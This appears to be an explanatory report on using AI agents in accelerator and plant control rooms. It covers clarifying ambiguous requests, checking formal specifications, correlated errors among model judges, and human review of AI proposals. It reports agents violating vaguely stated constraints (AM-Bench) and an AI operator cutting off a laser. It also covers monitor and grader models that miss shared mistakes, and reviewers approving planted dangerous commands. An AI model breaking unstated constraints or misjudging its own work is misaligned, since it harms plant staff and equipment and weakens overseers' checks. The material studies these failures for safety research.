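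An agent could score perfectly on unclear requests by asking a question every time, so a fair test also has to include clear ones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 156 clear tasks and counted the runs that changed nothing, missed the goal and ended in a question. These made up 2.6% of runs for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest share, and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest. Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest completion rate on the clear tasks, 94.2%, but it never asked a question in the office tests. A facility that chose its agent by success on clear requests could therefore easily pick one that guesses when a request is unclear.

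In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how unclear information affects the work itself. They wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that turns a model into an agent), for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions.

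When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that finished the task fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, the share that finished fell by only 2 points, but the share that respected the intended constraints fell by 73. The agents did the work but broke rules that the request had stated vaguely or left out, as an AI operator does when it cools the water by cutting off the laser.

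The study's design accounts for some of the drop, since each task came with tools that could break the rules as well as tools for the job. But another result suggests that the pattern is real. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answering the agents' questions by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. They found that answers would have let the agents finish much of the work they had left undone, but would not have prevented most of the constraint violations. We would expect this if agents ask when they are stuck, because a missing constraint doesn't stop them from doing the task. The result supports the sceptics on missing constraints, the kind of omission that matters most in a plant.

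The same data partly support the other side, because the rate of questions varied more between harnesses (the software around the model) than between models. Engineers can therefore probably influence the rate through the harness. Huang and colleagues recommend that harnesses support specific questions before any action that depends on the answer.

### Comparing independent translations

A system can check for ambiguity by translating the same request several times and comparing what the translations would do, rather than relying on the model's confidence. For "drop the feed by 20", one translation might subtract 20 litres per minute and another 20%. If the feed is at 80 litres per minute, the first would set it to 60 and the second to 64, so the system should ask the operator which was meant. If the feed is at 100, both would set it to 80, so the system can act without asking, even though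 the request is still ambiguous.

This also works for programs. "Stop the pump if the tank is low" might be translated into a program that restarts the pump when the tank refills, or into one that waits for someone to press start. Software can search for a sequence of inputs that makes the two programs behave differently, here a low level followed by a normal one. The AI operator can then ask, "When the tank refills, should the pump start again by itself?" A human operator can answer that without reading either program, and might never have thought to specify it.

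Comparing several translations of an instruction can miss errors, because the translations can agree and still be wrong. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate instructions into signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic with time limits and measured values. They sampled five translations of each instruction and checked whether the formulas were equivalent. The translations were wrong 77.8% of the time when the samples disagreed, and still 37.5% of the time when they agreed. About 48% of all the translations were wrong, which implies that more than half the errors occurred when all five samples agreed.

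Agreement between samples is therefore a poor reason to act, though disagreement is still a good reason to ask the operator. Using different models instead of repeated samples may help, as it did in ConformalNL2LTL, but different models can still make the same mistake, as all six did in the file-copying example from Councilman and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues combined disagreement with back-translation and calibrated a threshold for accepting a translation or declining to give one. They set a 10% limit on the share of all requests that the system would both accept and translate wrongly. To stay within that limit when translating into signal temporal logic, the system accepted only 34.7% of requests. Up to 29% of those could still be wrong, because the limit is a share of all requests, not just the accepted ones. An operator who heard "10% risk" would probably expect fewer errors than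 that. With a translator trained for another logic, which made far fewer errors, the system accepted 88.9% of requests under the same limit.

Part of the difficulty comes from the instructions themselves. The benchmark contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting correct answers, so no score based only on the sentence and its translation could be right every time. The missing information lies in what the speaker meant or in the situation. The ambiguity is easier to resolve in a control room, where the AI operator can check the logbook, the shift schedule and the state of the machine before deciding whether to ask a question.

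Wang and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar requests. Their software measures how far a request's wording is from a set of known requests before translating it, and sets aside the most unusual. When they calibrated the system on instructions of medium complexity and tested it on complex ones, this cut the share of accepted errors from 12.3% to 7.6%. When they calibrated it on complex instructions and tested it on medium ones, it made no difference, because the medium ones did not look unusual. A request based on a false belief would also get through, since its wording may be routine, and comparing translations would not catch it because they would all agree.

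### Questions during a fault

Asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the AI operator's preferred reading is wrong, L is the loss if it acts on a wrong reading, and c is the expected loss from waiting for an answer. Suppose pressure is rising in a beam pipe, a correct command would save the beam, and a wrong one would lose it, at a cost of 30 minutes. If a 20-second wait has a 2% chance of losing the beam, c is 0.6 minutes and the AI operator should ask whenever p is above 2%. If the fault is moving faster and the wait has a 30% chance of losing the beam, it should ask only when p is above 30%.

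The threshold in conformal prediction does not depend on L or c. Engineers could set a separate threshold for faults, but they would need past requests made during faults to calibrate it. A well-run facility may not have 99 such requests, and the next fault may be unlike the earlier ones.

Choosing better questions can also save time. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes choosing questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible readings. If the supply and the return are equally likely, asking which one the operator means removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If loop 1 is 90% likely and loop 2 is 10% likely, asking about the loop removes only 0.47 bits. An AI operator with time for one question would therefore ask about the supply and return.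 But entropy does not account for the consequences of a wrong reading. If loop 2 cools the laser, ruling out a 10% chance of changing the wrong loop may be more urgent.

While it waits, the AI operator can fetch readings, prepare the command for each interpretation of the request, and phrase the question so that a person can answer it with one key. For faults that leave no time even for this, engineers need to decide beforehand what the equipment will do.

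### What a control-room test would have to measure

The tests above used robots, office software and computer files, and most of them scored the agent against an answer the researchers had chosen. A control-room test should use real operator requests, including some made during faults. The operator who made each request should write down what they meant before seeing the AI's interpretation, because a plausible interpretation could change their account.

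The test should then report results separately for ambiguous words, missing details and false beliefs, since an agent that handles the first well may miss the last completely. For each kind, the most useful figure is the share of unclear requests on which the agent asked a relevant question before its first write. The test should also report the share of clear requests that the agent questioned unnecessarily and the time operators took to answer. It should weight each wrong command issued without a question by the damage it could do, so that a closed cooling valve counts more than a mislabelled plot.

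Such a test would need about 300 unclear requests to show an error rate below 1%. If one request in ten is unclear, engineers would have to collect about 3,000 in all. They should also leave some types of request out of calibration, to see whether the agent asks for clarification more often when it receives them.

Operators' false beliefs are hard to find in records because often nobody noticed them. In a training simulator, an instructor can create one by stopping a pump without telling the human operator. The instructor then waits for a request that assumes the pump is running, and records whether the AI operator points out the conflict or just carries out the request.

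## Can software check that the meaning survived?

A model checker verifies commands only against a formal specification, so its proof can be valid even when the specification misstates the operator's request and the pump does the wrong thing. A separate check has to compare the specification with the request, which is in ordinary language.

The problem is common even among specialists. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of verified programs. The benchmark's makers read its specifications by hand and judged about a tenth too weak and a further sixth poorly translated from the task.

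Supporters of automatic checking think a language model can make the comparison because it can read both texts. If they are right, the model would supply what the third view lacks, and operators would have less to review. Sceptics reply that a second model will tend to misread the request in the same places as the first, so it would add more reassurance than protection.

### From single tests to full specifications

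*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes several ways to make a request checkable. Its first example is an ambiguous request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. A single test with the right answer shows which result the user meant. Stronger specifications cover more cases but take more work. The table applies Lahiri's four levels of specification to the invented pump from the third view.

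| Level | Example for the pump | What software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | With the tank low and start pressed, the pump is off | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | An assertion in the program that fails if the pump is on while the tank is low | Checks it whenever the program runs |
| Logical contract | The same rule as a formula | Proves it for every possible input |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description of when the pump runs | Generates the program from it |

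Lahiri argues that even a partial specification is worth having if it covers the points where a misreading is most likely. His example is TiCoder, a system that writes several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they produce different results, and has the user pick the right result. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the improvement is large given that users only had to answer a few yes-or-no questions.

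Partial specifications also miss a lot. Language models wrote conditions that the outputs of Java functions should meet, and these caught only one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection. The conditions are still useful, because an older tool had missed some of the bugs they caught.

Lahiri admits that most of the research concerns self-contained functions. He lists changes to existing software as an open problem, because the intent behind a change includes all the current behaviour that should stay the same. Nearly every control-room request is a change of this kind, including the one to lower the cooling water to 18 degrees.

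### Measuring a specification without a program

Lahiri proposes judging a specification by whether it is sound, meaning it accepts correct behaviour, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect behaviour. Software can estimate soundness by checking whether the specification holds for the input and correct output of every test. It can estimate completeness by replacing each correct output with a wrong one and counting how often the specification rejects it.

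The pump example is simple enough to do this by hand. The low-level switch, the start button and the pump's previous state can each be on or off, which gives eight tests. Flipping the pump's output in each test gives eight wrong outputs.

| Specification | Wrong outputs it rejects |
|---|---|
| The pump is off when the tank is low | 4 of 8 |
| … and it runs when someone presses start and the tank is not low | 6 of 8 |
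| … and it never starts unless someone presses start | 7 of 8 |
| … and it keeps running until the tank is low | 8 of 8 |

All four versions are sound. The first is the one a permanently dead pump satisfies, and an engineer who saw its score of 50% would know to check it before anyone wrote a program.

This kind of measurement can catch errors that experts miss. Expert reviewers had given a "strong" rating to a specification for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but an empty result always satisfies that, even when the lists share elements. The automatic measure detected this flaw, and across the whole set it found three wrong ratings and two inconsistent specifications that people had missed.

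But someone has to supply the correct outputs for the eight pump tests. The last row of the table assumes that the pump should keep running after the operator releases the button. If the operator wanted it to stop, a score of 100% would be worthless. Lahiri accepts that only the user can settle such questions. His method asks the user about examples instead of a formula, which most people find much easier.

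### Describing the specification without seeing the request

Amster and colleagues try to compare the specification with the request directly, using back-translation. Their tool, claimcheck, splits the work between two language models. They argue that if a single model were shown both texts and asked whether they agree, reading "sort a list" in the request would incline it to see sorting in the specification.

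One of their examples is a request to remove the first element of an array and return the rest. The specification is a contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It requires the array, `a`, to contain at least one element and the result to equal the slice `a[0..a.Length - 1]`. A Dafny slice stops just before its second index, so this one leaves out the last element instead of the first. For the array 7, 8, 9, the result should be 8, 9, but the contract requires 7, 8, so a program that removes the wrong element passes verification.

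The tool works in two steps:

1. One model reads the contract but not the request. It writes that the result contains all the elements except the last one.
2. Another model reads that description and the request but not the contract. It reports that the request concerns the first element and the description concerns the last.

The comparison is then between two plain sentences, and the wording of the request cannot influence the description. When Amster and colleagues let the describing model see the request, the share of faulty specifications that the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

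### The test and its results

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal text. Of these, 362 are Dafny pairs from 62 textbook programs. The rest come from Putnam mathematics competition problems written in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, which are languages for machine-checked proofs.

Researchers usually make faulty pairs for such a test by damaging good ones, so a checker could score well just by noticing signs of editing. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues also edited good specifications without changing their meaning, for example by merging two conditions into one with "and". These rewrites make up 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs. Software proved each Dafny and Lean rewrite equivalent to its original. For the other two languages, the researchers used only rules of logic that always preserve meaning.

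The reported scores are macro recall, which is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications that the checker accepts and the percentage of faulty ones that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything therefore scores 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
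| claimcheck, with the judge also shown the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because claimcheck's judge receives the same list. Back-translation scores 4 to 6 points higher than that row. Showing the judge more of the evidence lowered the score in every language, mainly because the judge then disputed more of the faithful specifications.

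Even without the formal text, claimcheck flagged between 8% and 22% of the faithful specifications, depending on the language. These false alarms matter more in practice than in the test, where nearly half the specifications were faulty. Suppose a plant checks 1,000 specifications, of which 50 are faulty, and the tool does as well as it did on Dafny. It flags 47 of the faulty specifications and 79 of the 950 faithful ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. But only 3 faulty specifications get through instead of 50, which might well justify the extra reading.

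Macro recall also weights false alarms and missed faults equally. On Lean, claimcheck accepted many more of the faithful specifications than the single model with the list did, but it missed about 12% of the faulty ones, compared with about 4% for the single model. A plant might reasonably prefer the single model there, since a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time and a missed fault could damage equipment.

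A better judge may also make the method unnecessary. Amster and colleagues tried three other judges, using the version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the formal text. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 19 to 25 points higher with this version than in a single call with the plain prompt. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call, and once it had the list, claimcheck raised or lowered its score by less than a point. In three of the four languages, Gemini's single call with the plain prompt scored higher than the best version of claimcheck with the original judge. Nobody has published results for Gemini with that best version, so back-translation may still help a strong judge a little.

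Earlier evidence on back-translation is mixed. Mathesis, a 2025 project, compared the two methods on Lean statements written by language models. According to Amster and colleagues, back-translation did clearly worse, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Mathesis used an older model, but its errors were ones that language models had made, while the claimcheck benchmark uses faults planted by fixed rules or earlier researchers. In the Isabelle and Rocq sets, more than four in five faulty statements assert the opposite of the original, which is about the easiest fault to notice.

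### From textbook problems to control programs

A Putnam problem also contains everything needed to formalise it, unlike most requests from operators. Each specification in the benchmark is a single short statement. Koziolek and colleagues report that a plant's finished control logic can contain thousands of diagrams, and its requirements can fill hundreds of pages. A model comparing two documents of that length has far more places to miss a difference.

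The pump example shows a more basic limit of back-translation. Suppose the request was "stop the pump if the tank is low", and the specification contains only the rule that the pump is off when the tank is low. An accurate back-translation would be "whenever the tank is low, the pump is off". This matches the request, so the judge should accept the specification, even though it permits a pump that never runs. Back-translation can find differences between the specification and the request, but here both omit when the pump must run. The completeness measure would have detected this omission.

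The full set of four rules has the opposite problem. Its back-translation would include a behavior the operator never asked for, that the pump keeps running after someone releases the start button. A strict judge would dispute the specification. In a control room, that dispute might be the check's most useful output, because it identifies an assumption the operator can confirm or reject.

Engineers have equivalence checks for control programs, but these compare one formal text with another. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) describes a verifier for ladder diagrams, a form of PLC program that resembles a relay circuit. The verifier translates the diagram into its own model, then confirms that the translation was correct. This check takes little compute because the program has no loops within a scan, so one query to a logic solver covers every input of that scan. The check guarantees that the verifier's proof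 applies to the real program, but it can't show that the program is the one the operator wanted.

The agent's checklist review in Tu and colleagues' system comes closer to checking the request itself. The agent checks that every device named in the requirement appears in its program, that "above 20%" has not become "at least 20%", and that no alarm leaves an actuator in a hazardous state. In a test with one language model, adding this review raised the average match with the reference outputs from 23.1 to 30.3 out of 100. Part of the gain came from programs that had previously failed to compile. The review helped even though the agent checks its own work with the requirement in view, an arrangement that claimcheck's designers distrust.

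### Similar words and different commands

Some developers use a simpler check that scores how similar the translation is to the request or to a correct answer. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows why this misleads in air traffic control. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but they require the pilot to climb at different times.

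Chang and colleagues took 500 real instructions from controllers to pilots, and had five air traffic controllers mark the parts that matter, such as the callsign, altitude, runway and any condition. Another survey asked 40 controllers how serious it would be to get each part wrong. The researchers turned the answers into weights, then scored each translation as

exp( Σ wᵢ · log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ ),

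where wᵢ is the weight of a part, mᵢ is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not, and ε is 0.00001. If the wrong parts carry a fraction f of the total weight, the score is roughly 10^(−5f), so it falls steeply when an important part is wrong.

In one example, the model transcribed "flight level 240" as "flight level 250". An ordinary weighted average scores this error 0.68, because the callsign and the rest are correct, while the new score is 0.02. When the model named the wrong controller for the pilot to contact, a much less serious error, the average was 0.92 and the new score was 0.39.

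GPT-5.4, the best model in the basic test, scored 0.74 on the conventional measure, which counts all parts equally, and 0.54 on the new one. A lower score is expected on the new measure because it is harsher. GPT-5.4 got the action and all its required parts right in only 44% of instructions, a figure that is easier to interpret than either score. Some of the failures were harmless, since a model could lose credit for putting the right heading in the wrong part of its answer.

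The controllers' ratings provide better support. They rated 200 translations for acceptability, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the new score and 0.44 with the conventional one. Conditions also account for much of the gap. When Chang and colleagues made conditions optional, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.54 to 0.71. More than half of the instructions contained a condition, and plant requests often do too. Dropping the condition from "lower the cooling water to 18 once the laser is off" would be dangerous.

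A second experiment tested the skill that claimcheck's judge needs. Pilots repeat each instruction back to the controller, and the models had to decide whether a readback preserved the instruction's meaning. Of the 1,000 readbacks, 700 contained a planted error, so rejecting every one would have been right 70% of the time. With no examples to learn from, six models were right 71% to 79% of the time. They were worse at catching missing conditions than wrong values. The models were mostly small or older, and training raised one of the smallest from 71% to 95%. However, its training examples followed the same scheme as the test, and real pilots make mistakes that the scheme doesn't include.

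An industrial plant could copy the method by asking its own operators to rank the parts of a command by importance. A wrong loop or a missing condition would then outweigh any number of correct details. The plant would need to revise the weights whenever the consequences of an error changed, for example when the laser group started work.

### When the translator and the checker make the same mistake

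Adding a checker greatly reduces errors only if the checker and the translator fail on different cases. Suppose a translator gets 5% of requests wrong and a checker misses a tenth of those errors. Then 0.5% of requests get through with a wrong translation. If the checker instead shares the translator's misreading in half of those errors and misses a tenth of the rest, 2.75% get through, more than five times as many.

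Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different developers. Models grading less accurate models tended to score them too highly, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

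Adding more checkers helps less than people might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula converts n judges with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Changing the type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of grading model, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Some of those may not be errors, since the human graders disagreed with each other.

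Hiding information from the checker only partly solves this problem. Chen and colleagues had models write tests for their own PLC programs in a separate session, before any program existed, but they point out that this doesn't make a model's understanding independent. The tests' expected outputs were correct for about 84% of scans. In 21 cases, the system chose a wrong program over an available correct one because the wrong one passed more of the tests.

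Back-translation can miss an error if both steps make the same mistake. For example, "when" and "whenever" have different meanings in NASA's restricted English. A translator that confuses them may write "when the tank is low" where "whenever" is correct. If the describing model also confuses them, it will describe the command as "whenever", and the judge will report a perfect match. Engineers can prevent the second mistake by producing the description with fixed rules instead of a model, at least for formal languages that are simple enough.

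The other error is harder to remove. If the translator takes "cooling water" to mean the return water, an accurate description will mention the return setpoint, and a judge that reads the phrase the same way will accept it as what the operator asked for. Information from outside the models can help, such as a facility glossary that defines "cooling water" or a log of what this operator meant last time.

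The claimcheck results can't show how serious this is, because no language model translated the requests in that benchmark. When Amster and colleagues used Gemini as both describer and judge, the score changed by about a point at most, which suggests that sharing a model between those two steps does little harm. That result doesn't cover the case where the translator is also a related model. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how often judges make the same mistakes. For a control room, those examples should be real mistranslations that operators have corrected, because errors planted by a rule will rarely be ones that two models share.

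## Can operators catch a wrong translation?

Automatic checks miss some wrong translations, so the operator has to catch them during approval. Supporters of the fourth view expect this to work because operators know what they meant. Sceptics expect operators to approve almost anything that looks reasonable.

To catch a wrong translation, an operator must be able to read the proposal, predict what it will do to the plant, and stay attentive even though most proposals are right.

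### How many errors review leaves

Suppose an AI operator proposes 1,000 commands and mistranslates 5% of them, and the human operator catches 60% of the mistakes. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. The operator stops 30 of the 50 wrong commands, and the other 20 reach the machine. In general, the number that get through is

N × p × (1 − d),

where N is the number of commands, p the share mistranslated and d the share of mistakes the operator catches. If d falls to 30%, 35 wrong commands get through, and if it falls to 10%, 45 do. With no review at all, a better translator that made mistakes in only 2% of commands would also leave 20.

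Plausible mistakes are more likely to get through than obvious ones. Suppose half of the 50 mistakes are obvious, such as a temperature in the wrong unit, and half are plausible, such as the return setpoint in place of the supply setpoint. If the operator catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the plausible ones, the overall catch rate is still 60%, but 17 or 18 of the 20 missed mistakes are plausible.

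Now suppose engineers add software that stops every obvious mistake before the operator sees it. Of the remaining mistakes, 17 or 18 would get through, rather than the 10 an engineer would expect by assuming the operator still catches 60% of them. The operator would catch a smaller share because the software stops mostly what the operator would have caught anyway.

### Reading the notation

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic, the notation used for the pump's four properties. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The formulas described simple things, such as a panel with three lights.

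| Share of answers that were wrong | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Approving a specification involves reading, which was the easier task. The error rates are probably higher than for ordinary formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had exposed misunderstandings in an earlier round. Still, all the researchers had seen the notation before, and most worked in formal methods.

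Some of the mistakes would matter in a plant. Readers often supplied an "always" that a formula did not contain. A reader who did this with level_low → ¬pump would mistake it for the pump's safety rule, but without the G at the front it covers only the first scan. Many students also misread "until". In this logic, "the pump is off until the valve opens" requires the valve to open eventually. Half of the larger student group and nine of the 11 who thought aloud missed this kind of requirement when they translated formulas into English.

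### Predicting the effect

A reviewer can understand every symbol in a specification and still not see what it allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with signal temporal logic and a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each of 62 adults judged 30 specifications for a team of robots, deciding whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

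On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications in the test were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored 50%. Participants usually recognised the valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An engineer who took the same shortcut would picture a working pump that obeys the low-tank rule and never think of the dead pump.

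Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The symbols were therefore probably not the main obstacle, so plain-language summaries are unlikely to solve the problem. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

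Operators know their own plant far better than the participants knew the game, which was new to all of them. But the specifications in the game were short, the opposing robots never moved, and everything needed for the right answer was on the screen. An operator who reads "set the return water to 18 °C" must also know how much heat the equipment gives off to tell that the supply will fall to 13 °C.

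These results also contradict the common assumption that people can understand temporal-logic specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone except its own authors.

### When most proposals are right

Osprey's approval step now sits on top of Claude Code, so approval records from that coding agent are relevant to control rooms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier 2026 figure from Anthropic of 93%.

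A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The operator in the example above approves 970 of 1,000 commands, also 97%, while catching 60% of the mistakes. An operator who caught every mistake by an agent that was wrong 3% of the time would have the same approval rate, as would one who rejected 30 commands at random.

To separate these cases, researchers need proposals they know are wrong. Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test with 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would not have run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. At that rate, 43 of the 50 wrong commands in the example would get through.

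The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, so part of the drop may come from a change in which testers were being measured.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so an operator would presumably be more careful with an accelerator. But a return setpoint of 18 looks routine, whereas the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The automatic check could miss a wrong setpoint too, since it is designed to recognise destructive actions and a wrong setpoint may not look like one. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production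 infrastructure.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. This fits the argument for reviewing whole plans, since people evidently don't approve them by reflex. But a user may reject a plan because they have changed their mind or want more detail, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

People also switch approvals off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A control room that relies on approval would have to prevent operators from switching it off for writes to the machine.

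### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured it in a simulated control task. After training, 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's life-support system and had to identify faults such as a leaking valve. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a fourth group worked without one. The researchers warned participants that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it.

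The aid was right until near the end, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 participants with an aid followed that diagnosis. Of the 14 participants without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 participants who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the participants who caught the error slowed down. Requiring operators to open the relevant readings before they approve a command may therefore achieve less than designers hope.

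One version of the aid also carried out the repair once the participant confirmed it, much as an AI operator acts after approval. Its users identified faults in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups, and did fewer of the checks that the most complex faults required. They were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out a difference.

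The aids were still useful. When they were right, participants identified nearly every fault, while the group without an aid averaged about 91%. At these rates, people would do better without an aid only if it were wrong more than about one time in five. That estimate assumes people would keep following 43% of wrong diagnoses as these became more common, which is probably too pessimistic, and it treats all mistakes as equally serious.

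Training helps operators catch a kind of failure only if it includes that kind. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training. Those participants later overlooked fewer faults that the aid had missed, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as the others. Operators who have only seen an agent fail to respond may likewise be unprepared for one that responds with the wrong channel.

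The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

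Control rooms may differ from these settings because operators work in crews and follow written procedures. A related laboratory finding is that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), who studied licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, consider the support for this finding weak in complex work. In a small pilot by Murchison, Bruneau and colleagues, two operators received wrong information on their displays but could still keep the simulated plant safe by relying on procedures and safety systems. The pilot tested wrong readings rather than wrong advice, but it suggests that a crew can avoid an accident without noticing every error.

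### Read-back in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have for decades made a similar check, listening for mistakes when pilots read instructions back. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix compared recordings from US approach control and found that the share of full read-backs rose from 60% in a 1996 study to more than 82% in 2004.

Estimates of how often read-backs are wrong vary widely. Studies of US frequencies in the 1990s found about one error an hour. Controllers on en-route frequencies made roughly 100 transmissions an hour at the time, so the error rate was about 1%. A later study of approach control found that 6% of read-backs contained errors and that controllers failed to correct 92% of those errors. Differences in method may explain much of the gap, and some of the uncorrected errors may have been too minor to mention. If the later figures are right, about 55 of every 1,000 read-backs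 contain an error that the controller doesn't correct.

In the approach sectors that Prinzo and colleagues studied, a new aircraft made contact every 86 seconds and each took up about 76 seconds of airtime, so the frequency was rarely quiet. Pilots also make more errors when instructions are complex, which is why researchers advised controllers to keep messages short. An operator who has to approve a long plan during a fault is similarly busy and has complex instructions to check.

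Read-back is also too simple a check for an AI operator. Pilots and controllers share a vocabulary, so repeating the words is usually enough to expose a wrong altitude. But if an AI operator repeats "bring the cooling water down to 18 degrees", the human operator doesn't learn which setpoint it chose. The AI has to name the setpoint, which a back-translation of the command would include.

### Ways of presenting a proposal

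If an AI operator misreads "drop the feed by 20" as 20% when the feed is at 80 litres per minute, it could present its proposal in several ways:

| Form | What the operator sees | Evidence from tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Code or formula | `feed := 0.8 * feed;` | Greenman and colleagues and Siu and colleagues found many errors in reading formulas |
| Plain-language summary | "Reduce the feed by 20%" | People preferred text to formulas but were no more accurate with it |
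| Examples | "A feed of 80 becomes 64, and a feed of 100 becomes 80" | Developers judged programs far more accurately with TiCoder's examples |
| Predicted trend | A graph of the flow settling at 64 | None in the studies discussed here |
| Difference from the present state | "Feed: 80 → 64, a fall of 16" | None in the studies discussed here |

The difference is probably the best choice for this request, because an operator who wanted a fall of 20 has a good chance of noticing a fall of 16. The predicted trend would look normal despite the error.

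For the cooling water, the trend would be more useful. "Return water: 27 → 18" contains the number the operator asked for, and a busy operator might not notice the word "return". A graph of the supply falling to 13, with a line at 14 where the pipes start to drip, would be much harder to miss. But drawing the graph requires an accurate model of the plant, and somebody has to think to include the line.

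*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display that combines several of these forms. The display shows the most likely diagnosis, the evidence for it, trends in the relevant readings and the time left before the reactor shuts down. Other possible diagnoses appear only when the operator selects the most likely one, so an operator who already trusts that diagnosis may never see them. The paper does not test the design on operators.

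As a different remedy, Siu and colleagues propose having people choose between several specifications instead of approving one. An operator who has to choose between 60 and 64 litres per minute can't just say yes. This would counter the habit of agreeing, but only if the correct reading is one of the options. They recommend it as an idea to explore, not a tested method.

A facility could compare these displays by measuring how many mistakes its own operators catch with each one. As in Anthropic's test, software could occasionally show a wrong proposal and refuse to carry it out even if the operator approves. The planted mistakes should be plausible. About 90 for each display would be enough to estimate a detection rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points. If one proposal in 100 were planted, that would take about 9,000 proposals per display, so a training simulator would be quicker.

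The test should also vary the agent's error rate. Researchers quoted in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) recommend evaluating people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor performance from the algorithm. Operators who catch most mistakes from an agent that is often wrong may catch a much smaller share once it has been right for a month.

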